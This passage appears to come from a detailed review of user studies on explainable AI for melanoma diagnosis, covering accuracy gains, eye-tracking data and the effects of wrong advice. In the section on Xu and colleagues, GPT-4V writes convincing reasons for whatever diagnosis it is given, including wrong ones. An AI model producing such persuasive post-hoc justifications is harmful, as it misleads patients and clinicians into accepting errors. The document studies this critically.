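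Researchers usually separate these effects with a crossover design, in which participants or cases go through the conditions in different orders. Twelve of the studies in the systematic review (41.4%) used one. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, for example, 16 readers each assessed 15 prostate scans with the software and 15 without it. Four weeks later, they read the scans again with the two sets swapped.

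Half of the participants could have received explained advice in November and plain advice in December, with the order reversed for the other half. If accuracy and confidence were higher with explanations in both groups, practice could not be the reason. However, participants who had already read an explanation might remember it when they later saw the same lesion with plain advice, which would make the measured benefit too small.

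Giving one group plain advice twice would avoid that difficulty. If that group's average confidence had risen from 7.52 to 7.70 the second time, repetition would explain 0.18 of the 0.26-point increase, leaving 0.08 for the explanations. Chanda and colleagues had no such group, so we don't know how much of the increase came from the explanations. The rise in accuracy with plain advice could also partly reflect repetition, since it too followed an earlier round, but it is much larger and agrees with other studies of classifiers as diagnostic aids.

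The *Peer Review File* contains comments from two reviewers, neither of whom mentioned the fixed order or asked how the percentages for confidence and trust had been calculated. One, an expert in melanoma pathology, found the conclusions strongly supported by the data. The other, an expert in machine learning, raised ten points, mostly about the classifier and the design of its explanations. This second reviewer treated the link between trust and shared criteria as proven, and asked whether the system could be steered towards what people prefer.

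### Text, region and certainty together

Explained advice added the names of the criteria, the marked regions and the strength of the evidence to the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute the results only to the combination. The machine-learning reviewer asked why they had combined the three. They replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had first considered marking regions alone, but that this would have left dermatologists guessing why a region mattered. The dermatologists who advised them wanted text, location and certainty together, and most respondents in a survey by the same research group preferred explanations that combined images and text.

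The clinicians' preferences don't show which part of the explanations helps them. The researchers call the separate effects an open question and planned further work on it. Trust ratings were the same whether or not the system had strong evidence, which is weak evidence that the wording about certainty contributed little to the rise in trust. The ratings don't show how much the criteria or the regions contributed.

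A study could test the two parts of the explanation separately by showing some participants the names of the criteria without the regions and others the regions without the names. It would also need a group that saw convincing but irrelevant criteria, such as those from another lesion with the same diagnosis. If trust rose just as much in that group, participants would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its content.

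## The eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists

The 2024 study left open whether explained advice makes dermatologists more accurate than plain advice. Chanda and colleagues tested this again between December 2023 and June 2024, with a revised classifier and a simpler task, and published the results in May 2025. This time, balanced accuracy was 2.8 points higher with explanations, a statistically significant difference. The team also recorded participants' eye movements, because ratings of trust and confidence are subjective and people may give the answer they think the researchers expect.

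### Sixteen images, twice

Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images, eight of melanomas and eight of nevi, with plain advice. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images in the same order with explained advice. Nobody told them that the images were the same or that half of them showed melanomas. Chanda and colleagues used three sets of 16 images, so the whole study covered 48 lesions.

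The dermatologists saw the classifier's advice together with the image and had no round without it, so the study can't show how much the classifier itself helped. The explanation consisted of one criterion and its marked region. It came from the version of the classifier with separate outputs for the criteria and the diagnosis, so the criterion on the screen had not determined the classifier's diagnosis.

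Most participants worked at their own computers, where software estimated their gaze from the webcam. They had to calibrate the software, sit facing a light source and keep their heads still. Another 25 dermatologists took part on site and wore a dedicated eye tracker, which is more precise.

The article gives two sizes for the webcam group. According to its methods section, 53 dermatologists finished the round with plain advice and three of them missed the deadline for the next round, which leaves 50. But the accuracy results are for 51, which is the number needed to reach the study's total of 76.

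### Less than half an image

| Group | Participants | Plain advice | Explained advice | Change in points | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 3.2 | 0.018 |
| Dedicated tracker | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| All | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 | 0.013 |

With eight melanomas and eight nevi, one more correct diagnosis raises a participant's balanced accuracy by 100/16 = 6.25 points. The average gain in images is therefore

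$$\frac{2.8}{6.25} \approx 0.45$$

This gain is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per participant, or about 34 among 1,216 diagnoses. Gains of this size occur elsewhere in medical imaging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations that show similar examples.

Of the 76 participants, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same. Chanda and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.29, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. That standard deviation must be about 9.7 points (2.8/0.29), so scores commonly changed by one or two images between rounds. Years of experience made no difference to the benefit (a rank correlation of −0.08).

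The group with the dedicated tracker gained nearly as much as the webcam group, but its gain was not statistically significant, probably because it had only 25 members. The dedicated-tracker group was more accurate in both rounds. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the controlled setting helped people concentrate, or that different kinds of dermatologists took part.

### What a fixation can show

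When people look at a picture, their eyes jump from point to point and pause briefly at each. The eye takes in detail during these pauses, which are called fixations. Fixations typically last 200 to 300 milliseconds in reading, and they averaged 309 milliseconds in this study.

A fixation count measures how much someone looked, but not why. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, warn that long viewing may reflect interest, effort or difficulty, and that looking back at the same spot may be a useful comparison or a sign of confusion. They recommend combining gaze data with other measures, such as accuracy, reaction times and interviews.

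Chanda and colleagues treat more fixations as a sign of greater cognitive load, or mental effort. But according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, a display with more to look at leads to more and shorter fixations, while hard thinking leads to fewer and longer ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Perceptual Load and Cognitive Load by Fixation-Related Information of Eye Movements*, used a modified video game to vary these two demands separately, because earlier studies of fixations and workload had contradicted each other. If this distinction holds for dermoscopy, a higher fixation count may only mean that there was more on the screen.

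The definition of a fixation also varies. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found a wide range of definitions. They add that head-worn trackers measure gaze relative to the head, and screen-based ones relative to the screen. If someone turns her head while looking at one point, a head-worn tracker can register movement where a screen-based one registers none, so fixation counts from the two kinds of device may not be comparable, even if they appear to be.

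### More looking with explanations

Gaze data exist for 753 of the 1,216 diagnoses in each round. They cover all 400 diagnoses made with the dedicated tracker but only 353, fewer than half, of those made with webcams.

| Average fixations per image | Plain advice, participant agreed | Plain advice, participant disagreed | Explained advice, participant agreed | Explained advice, participant disagreed |
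|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 8.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Dedicated tracker | 19.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| All | 14.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Participants made more fixations when they disagreed with the classifier, in both rounds and with both kinds of tracker. Chanda and colleagues think disagreement makes dermatologists re-examine the lesion. That is plausible, but difficult lesions could produce the same pattern, because they take longer to examine and cause more disagreement. Dermatologists who look at every lesion for a long time may also disagree more often.

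Participants also made more fixations when they were shown explanations. Averaged over agreement and disagreement, the count rose from about 15.0 to 17.5 per image, which at 309 milliseconds per fixation adds about three quarters of a second. The obvious reason is that the screen now also showed a text and a polygon. The increase is surprisingly small, because the criterion in the article's example is 16 words long, and reading that many words normally takes more than two or three fixations. Either many participants skimmed the text or they spent less time on the lesion. The software recorded where on the screen people looked, so Chanda and colleagues could have counted the fixations on the explanation separately, but the results in the article are totals for the whole screen.

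More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. With outliers removed, the rank correlation between experience and number of fixations was −0.44 with plain advice and −0.31 with explained advice. It was much stronger with the dedicated tracker (−0.78 and −0.61). Neither correlation was significant in the webcam group, and the article gives the one for explained advice as +0.37, possibly because a minus sign is missing. In an earlier study by Dreiseitl and colleagues, which Chanda and colleagues describe, 16 participants examined 28 images of skin lesions without a classifier. The experts in that study also made fewer fixations, and they were faster and more accurate.

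### Difficult lesions

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether difficult lesions attract more fixations. They measured difficulty by how much the dermatologists disagreed with one another, using entropy. If a share $p$ of them call a lesion melanoma, its entropy in the usual form is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, so a lesion that everyone gets wrong counts as easy. It is 0.54 if one in eight disagrees with the rest, and 1 if they split evenly.

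| Correlation between fixations and difficulty | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Dedicated tracker | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.14 | 0.01 |

With explanations, the correlation is close to zero in the combined data, but it is 0.13 and statistically significant in each group. Combining two groups can hide a correlation if one group makes more fixations overall and has fewer difficult lesions. In the invented example below, both groups average two more fixations on difficult lesions than on easy ones, but the combined averages are equal.

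| | Easy lesions | Difficult lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 8 fixations (30 diagnoses) | 10 fixations (40 diagnoses) |
| Dedicated tracker | 22 fixations (40 diagnoses) | 24 fixations (30 diagnoses) |
| Combined average | 16 | 16 |

Something like this probably happened in the study, because the dedicated tracker recorded roughly twice as many fixations as the webcams. The separate correlations are more reliable, and they show that participants still looked slightly more at difficult lesions when they had explanations.

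### The claim about endurance

The German Cancer Research Center's press release about this study, *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists* (2025), claims that dermatologists given AI advice with explanations showed "significantly less fatigue when assessing challenging cases", and that these cases took them less effort than with advice alone. Titus Brinker, the senior author, adds that explanations can support endurance and help prevent fatigue when the caseload is high.

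The researchers did not ask participants how tired they were, and the article reports no physical sign of fatigue, such as blink rate. Blink rate tends to rise with fatigue and time on task, although *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* notes that visually demanding work suppresses it. The sessions were also too short to test endurance, because Chanda and colleagues chose 16 images after people in a pilot study grew tired with more than 20.

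The fixation counts don't support the claim about effort either. They were higher with explanations, including when participants disagreed with the classifier (22.7 compared with 19.6). In the article itself, Chanda and colleagues write that explanations "did not reduce the cognitive load but perhaps redirected it".

The claim most likely comes from the drop in the combined correlation from 0.14 to 0.01. In their 2024 preprint, Chanda and colleagues had already stressed that fixations were not linked to difficulty when the advice came with explanations. Even if that were right, it would not mean that difficult lesions took less effort, since the correlation would also disappear if people looked longer at the easy lesions, for example if every image now came with a sentence to read.

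To test endurance, researchers could have dermatologists assess a hundred or more lesions in one sitting. Half of the dermatologists would get plain advice and half would get advice with explanations, and the researchers would compare how quickly each group's accuracy declines.

### Why the gain was larger than in 2024

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| Different lesions | 196 | 48 |
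| Earlier rounds before explained advice | Unaided, then plain advice | Plain advice |
| Classifier's balanced accuracy | 81% | 86.5% |
| Balanced accuracy, plain advice | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Balanced accuracy, explained advice | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Change in points | 0.9 (P = 0.34) | 2.8 (P = 0.013) |
| Participants who did better | 45% | 45% |
| Participants who did worse | 29% | 26% |
| Participants who scored the same | 26% | 29% |

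Chanda and colleagues attribute the larger gain to a better classifier, explanations that named only one criterion, and no longer asking participants to rate their confidence and trust. Dropping the ratings is unlikely to have mattered much, since participants in the 2024 study gave them with both kinds of advice.

The better classifier accounts for participants' higher accuracy in both rounds, but for little of the larger gain. Suppose explanations lead participants to follow the classifier on an extra 2% of images, about as many as in both studies, and the classifier is as accurate on these images as it is overall. With a classifier that is right 81% of the time, participants' accuracy rises by 2 × (0.81 − 0.19), or 1.2 points. At 86.5%, it rises by 2 × (0.865 − 0.135), or 1.5 points. The better classifier would then account for about 0.2 of the 1.9 points between the two results.

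Showing a single criterion is the most plausible of the three, because a short explanation is easier to check. But the two displays may have differed less than the 2025 article implies by describing the 2024 system as showing every detected criterion. In the methods section of the 2024 article, Chanda and colleagues write that they showed a separate explanation only for criteria with a score above 0.7. If none reached that score, they showed only the top-scoring one, so participants would already have seen a single criterion in those cases. Nobody has compared one criterion with several on the same lesions.

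### Practice, chance and 48 lesions

The gain may also have causes unrelated to explanations. Explained advice came last in both studies, so practice could have contributed to both results. It may have contributed more in 2025, because people usually improve most between their first and second attempts at a task, and explained advice came with the second attempt in 2025 but the third in 2024. Chanda and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have been more diligent in one round than in the other.

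Chance is another possibility. With 76 participants, a P value of 0.013 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.0 points, so the true gain could be very small. A simpler test that only counts how many people improved (34) and got worse (20) gives a P value of about 0.08. The 2024 study had nearly the same result on this test, with 52 improving, 34 getting worse and a P value of about 0.07.

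The reported test also treats the lesions as fixed, so it tests whether other dermatologists would gain from explanations of these 48 lesions, but not whether anyone would gain on different lesions. About 25 participants saw each lesion. If the explanations for just three lesions each led 11 more participants to the correct diagnosis, they would account for 33 of the roughly 34 additional correct diagnoses, and the other 45 explanations could have been useless on average. This is less of a problem for the 2024 study, which had about four times as many lesions and only about eight participants for each. Statistical methods that treat both the participants and the lesions as samples would probably give a wider interval for the 2025 gain. Chanda and colleagues have published the participants' answers, so others could run such an analysis.

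The choice of lesions also limits how far the gain applies to clinical practice. All had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and half were melanomas, whereas most moles a dermatologist sees are clearly benign. In a clinic, dermatologists would also know the patient's age and history, which the participants didn't.

### Two compatible estimates

It is tempting to conclude that explanations failed in 2024 and worked in 2025, since only the later result was significant. But the difference between the two gains is itself well within the range of chance. The standard error is about 1.1 points for the 2025 gain and 0.9 for the 2024 gain, working back from the P values. The difference between the gains is 1.9 points, and its standard error is

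$$\sqrt{1.1^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.4$$

The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −0.9 to 4.7 points, which includes zero. The 2024 figure is approximate because Chanda and colleagues adjusted that study's P values for multiple comparisons, so the true standard error may be smaller. But even if the 2024 gain were known exactly, the difference would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2.

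If both studies measured the same effect, the best estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise study. That average is about 1.7 points, or roughly one more correct diagnosis when four dermatologists each assess 16 lesions. It still includes any benefit from practice.

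## Other user studies and the problem of wrong advice

Chanda and colleagues' two studies suggest a small average gain from explanations, but an average over all lesions can hide two opposite effects. An explanation may persuade a dermatologist to accept a correct diagnosis she would have rejected or a wrong one she would have caught, so more trust in the classifier is clearly good only when its diagnosis is correct.

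### An 80% accurate classifier

Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 lesions, each either a melanoma or a nevus. A dermatologist who sees its advice is correct whenever she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. If $q$ is the classifier's accuracy, $r$ the share of right advice she accepts and $w$ the share of wrong advice she accepts, her own accuracy is

$$A = q\,r + (1-q)(1-w)$$

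The table compares plain advice with four imaginary explanations.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 85% | 60% | 68 + 8 = 76 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 40% | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| Explanation that raises acceptance equally | 90% | 65% | 72 + 7 = 79 |
| Explanation that mostly makes errors convincing | 90% | 80% | 72 + 4 = 76 |
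| Explanation that convinces her of everything | 100% | 100% | 80 + 0 = 80 |

Her accuracy improves even if her acceptance of right and wrong advice rises equally, because right advice is four times as common. The benefit disappears only if her acceptance of wrong advice rises four times as much, as in the fourth row. But if she accepts everything, she only matches the classifier's accuracy. To beat it, she has to overrule it correctly more often than incorrectly. With plain advice, she overrules it correctly on 8 lesions and incorrectly on 12, so she scores 76, compared with the classifier's 80.

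The formula also counts all errors equally, although some are more harmful than others. If she accepts a wrong diagnosis of melanoma, the patient loses a harmless mole, whereas a melanoma may keep growing if she accepts a wrong diagnosis of nevus.

### Wrong advice in the 2024 study

Chanda and colleagues (2024) reported how often the 116 clinicians agreed with the classifier, both overall and when it was wrong. They did not report how often clinicians agreed when it was right, but that rate can be estimated from the other two if the classifier was right on 81% of the lesions.

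| Agreement with the classifier | Plain advice | Explained advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advice | 77.1% | 79.5% | 2.4 |
| Wrong advice | 63.0% | 67.9% | 4.8 |
| Right advice (estimated) | about 80% | about 82% | about 2 |

Agreement rose more for wrong advice than for right advice, which is the opposite of what an explanation should achieve. This would also explain why higher agreement with a fairly good classifier brought so little accuracy. If $\Delta$ stands for the change from plain to explained advice, the formula above gives

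$$\Delta A = \Delta(\text{overall agreement}) - 2(1-q)\,\Delta w$$

With the study's figures, that is 2.4 − 2 × 0.19 × 4.8, or about 0.6 points, close to the 0.9 points that Chanda and colleagues measured.

The rise in agreement with wrong advice wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.126), and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points. At the lower end, explanations would make clinicians slightly better at resisting errors, while at the upper end clinicians would accept about one more in every nine wrong diagnoses. If overall agreement still rose by 2.4 points, accuracy would rise by 2.9 points at the lower end and fall by 1.7 at the upper end. The study therefore can't show whether explanations are safe or harmful when the classifier is wrong.

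The interval is wide because wrong advice was rare. Each clinician assessed 14 different lesions, so the classifier was wrong on only two or three of them. Chanda and colleagues call for more research on the effects of erroneous predictions.

One concern with explanations that resemble a dermatologist's is that they may make a classifier's mistakes seem more acceptable. Chanda and colleagues cite work by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues on general tasks, such as estimating people's ages from photographs, in which participants thought a machine was more accurate and useful if its errors resembled human ones. A classifier that mistakes a nevus for a melanoma and cites thick net-like lines is making an error that a colleague might make. Dermatologists may find that error easier to forgive, or easier to check, than a diagnosis given without a reason.

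### Being persuaded and making the same mistake

A clinician can agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it. People and classifiers misjudge some of the same lesions, so the 63% includes mistakes that the clinicians would have made on their own. To measure persuasion, researchers have to look at cases where a person's unaided answer differs from the advice.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how often people adopted advice that contradicted their own answer. They used ten collections of human decisions, including the 2024 melanoma study and others on tasks such as finding lesions during colonoscopy and recognising faked videos. People adopted the contradicting advice in 34% of cases when it was right, and in 20% when it was wrong and their own answer was correct.

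Berger and colleagues treat this as a problem of signal detection, in which the "signal" is that the advice is right. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right advice that people adopt after disagreeing with it, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong advice that they adopt. The standard formulas separate the ability to tell right advice from wrong ($d'$) from a general reluctance to take advice ($c$):

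$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. For rates of 34% and 20%, $d'$ is about 0.4 and $c$ is about 0.6. A $d'$ of 0 means no ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a positive $c$ means reluctance to take advice. People were therefore poor judges of the advice and also took too little of it.

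If $p_H$ is a person's unaided accuracy and $p_{AI}$ the classifier's, accuracy with advice is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-F) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,H$$

Clinicians in the melanoma study were about 66% accurate without advice, and the classifier was 81% accurate. With the average rates from the ten collections, the formula gives 73%, very close to the clinicians' accuracy with advice. If explanations raised $H$ from 34% to 50% without changing $F$, accuracy would rise to about 77%. Raising $F$ by 16 points instead would increase accuracy only to 75%.

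Berger and colleagues found that explained advice did not improve on plain advice in the melanoma data. They reanalysed the same answers as Chanda and colleagues, so their finding isn't independent evidence. Their broader comparison of ten collections is more informative. Four of the collections included explanations, in 16 variants, and Berger and colleagues saw no clear overall pattern of explanations helping people tell right advice from wrong. However, most of the variants concerned online reviews, and only one used dermoscopic criteria.

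One proposal is to have a clinician and the classifier diagnose the lesion independently. If they agree, the diagnosis stands. If they disagree, a second clinician decides without seeing the classifier's advice. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using the clinicians' unaided answers from the melanoma study. Accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than when clinicians saw the classifier's advice with explanations.

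The procedure is worse at stopping wrong advice. Across all ten collections, it was about 12 points less accurate than people who had the AI's advice when the AI was wrong, but 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the gains outweighed the losses. The procedure also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the collection, and a busy clinic may not have one to spare.

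### Lay people and written reasons

The best evidence on how different explanations affect people when the advice is wrong comes from an experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught 623 people without medical training the ABCDE rule, a naked-eye checklist for melanoma. Each person then judged whether each of 12 ordinary photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two.

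Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, and all of them saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. The first group saw nothing else, the second also got a Grad-CAM heat map, the third got three similar images with the same diagnosis, and the fourth got written reasons, mostly in terms of the ABCDE criteria. The table shows how much accuracy changed after participants saw the advice.

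| Change in accuracy (points) | All photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The order is the same in every column. The more an explanation helped when the classifier was right, the more it hurt when the classifier was wrong. We would expect this if explanations simply made people follow the advice more. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives matching figures for written reasons, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

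The differences between the groups are less certain than their order suggests. When the advice was wrong, the extra loss of accuracy from written reasons compared with plain advice was not significant (P = 0.108), and neither was the extra gain when the advice was right (P = 0.183). With written reasons, however, accuracy depended significantly more on whether the classifier was right (P = 0.032). Xu and colleagues made the same comparison for heat maps and similar images, and correcting for three tests would raise the P value of 0.032 to about 0.1.

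Written reasons also had the best result overall, which is easy to forget when reading about the 21-point loss. Compared with plain advice, they added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. They come out ahead if

$$4.8\,q > 6.5\,(1-q)$$

which holds for any classifier that is right more than about 58% of the time. The calculation assumes that people would react in the same way to a less accurate classifier. It also counts all errors equally, and the advice did not help equally with both diagnoses. Averaged over all four groups, it raised accuracy on nevi by about 11 points but hardly changed it on melanomas.

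### Reasons for any diagnosis

GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the reasons in this experiment. Xu and colleagues gave it the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain that diagnosis using only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis.

In one example from Xu and colleagues, the classifier mistook an atypical nevus for a melanoma, and the written reasons cited its asymmetry, border and colour. Xu and colleagues say that such texts rarely invented a feature but often relied on ambiguous criteria that were only partly present. A reader who checked the photograph would have found some support for each reason, even though the diagnosis was wrong.

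This is a general weakness of explaining diagnoses with criteria, because many nevi have features that also count towards melanoma. It is probably worse when a model generates its explanation after receiving the diagnosis, since it can produce reasons for either answer. In Chanda and colleagues' two systems, neither network receives a diagnosis to justify.

The quality of the text seemed to matter little to lay people. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the classifier was right, people gained more from poorly rated written reasons than from poorly rated heat maps or similar images. When it was wrong, written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent story takes less effort to accept than a heat map, which people must interpret themselves. They also acknowledge that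 their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident.

### Primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who might be expected to check a written reason against what they know. The task was much harder. The physicians had to name the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options, and the main cases showed four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis. Unaided, they gave the right disease as their first answer only 11.5% of the time.

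| Rise in accuracy (points) | First answer correct | Correct answer among first three |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written reasons | 17.7 | 36.9 |

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. That is true of their first answers, but they did better with heat maps when any of three answers counted. They did worst with written reasons on both measures. On first answers, they scored 8 points lower with written reasons than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is premature to conclude that written reasons harm physicians' performance.

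Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which they attribute to medical expertise. The physicians' low starting accuracy is at least as good an explanation, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time can't lose 21 percentage points. If a physician would have wrongly answered "psoriasis" and switches to the classifier's wrong answer of "Lyme disease", she has followed bad advice, but her score for that case is still zero. Lay people in the melanoma task started at about 70%, so they had more right answers to lose by following wrong advice.

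To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the classifier was right. But this definition also includes a student who ignored the advice and got the difficult cases wrong on her own. Less knowledgeable people will do that more often, so the comparison can't show how much more the students followed wrong advice.

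One benefit of written reasons was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without any advice (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). This could help in practice, because a doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can ask a colleague or order a biopsy.

The timing of the advice also seemed to matter. Half of the participants in each experiment gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and the others saw it straight away. Among physicians with written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the case for answering first depends on this imperfect measure of deference.

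Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the experiments who had earlier argued for validating classifiers instead of explaining them, told Zewe that wrong advice hurts lay people more than right advice helps them. The melanoma figures support this per photograph, but advice still improved lay people's results overall because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong.

### Explanations as drawings

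Zhang and colleagues report that SketchXplain's drawings, which trace the visible signs of each criterion, supported lay people's diagnoses of skin lesions better than the alternatives. Their user study on skin lesions was qualitative, so it can show how people read and misread the drawings, but not how often a drawing would lead them to accept a wrong diagnosis.

SketchXplain also had a larger quantitative test, but it was on facial expressions. 176 people saw photographs, heat maps or drawings for a fraction of a second and chose the expression each one conveyed. When the pictures appeared for only a thirtieth of a second, people matched the classifier's answer more often from SketchXplain's drawings than from the photographs.

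The score measured agreement with the classifier, whether or not the classifier was right. A drawing that quickly conveys "angry" will do so just as quickly when the face is actually sad. The same would apply to a drawing of a ragged border that the classifier had wrongly detected in a nevus. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that how easily people understand an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors.

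### Testing dermatologists on wrong advice

Neither of Xu and colleagues' experiments can replace a test with dermatologists, who can recognise dermoscopic criteria and know how often nevi have them. The main obstacle to such a test is the amount of wrong advice it needs. Halving the width of Chanda and colleagues' interval, to about 3 points either side of the estimate, would require roughly four times as much wrong advice. With the same number of clinicians, each would have to assess 56 lesions, but people in the pilot for the 2025 study grew tired with more than 20.

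Researchers could instead include more of the lesions that the classifier gets wrong. With 20 lesions and six errors, each dermatologist would see more than twice as much wrong advice as in 2024, and the interval would extend about 4 points on either side. But the classifier would be right on only 70% of these lesions, and dermatologists who noticed this would trust it less than they would in a clinic. Telling them its usual accuracy would mislead them.

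Participants should also record a diagnosis before they see any advice, so that the researchers can tell whether wrong advice changed their minds or they had already made the same mistake. Half the participants could then see the advice alone and half could see it with an explanation, on the same lesions. The results should report melanomas misclassified as nevi separately from nevi misclassified as melanomas, since a dermatologist who accepts the first kind of error may send a patient home with cancer.
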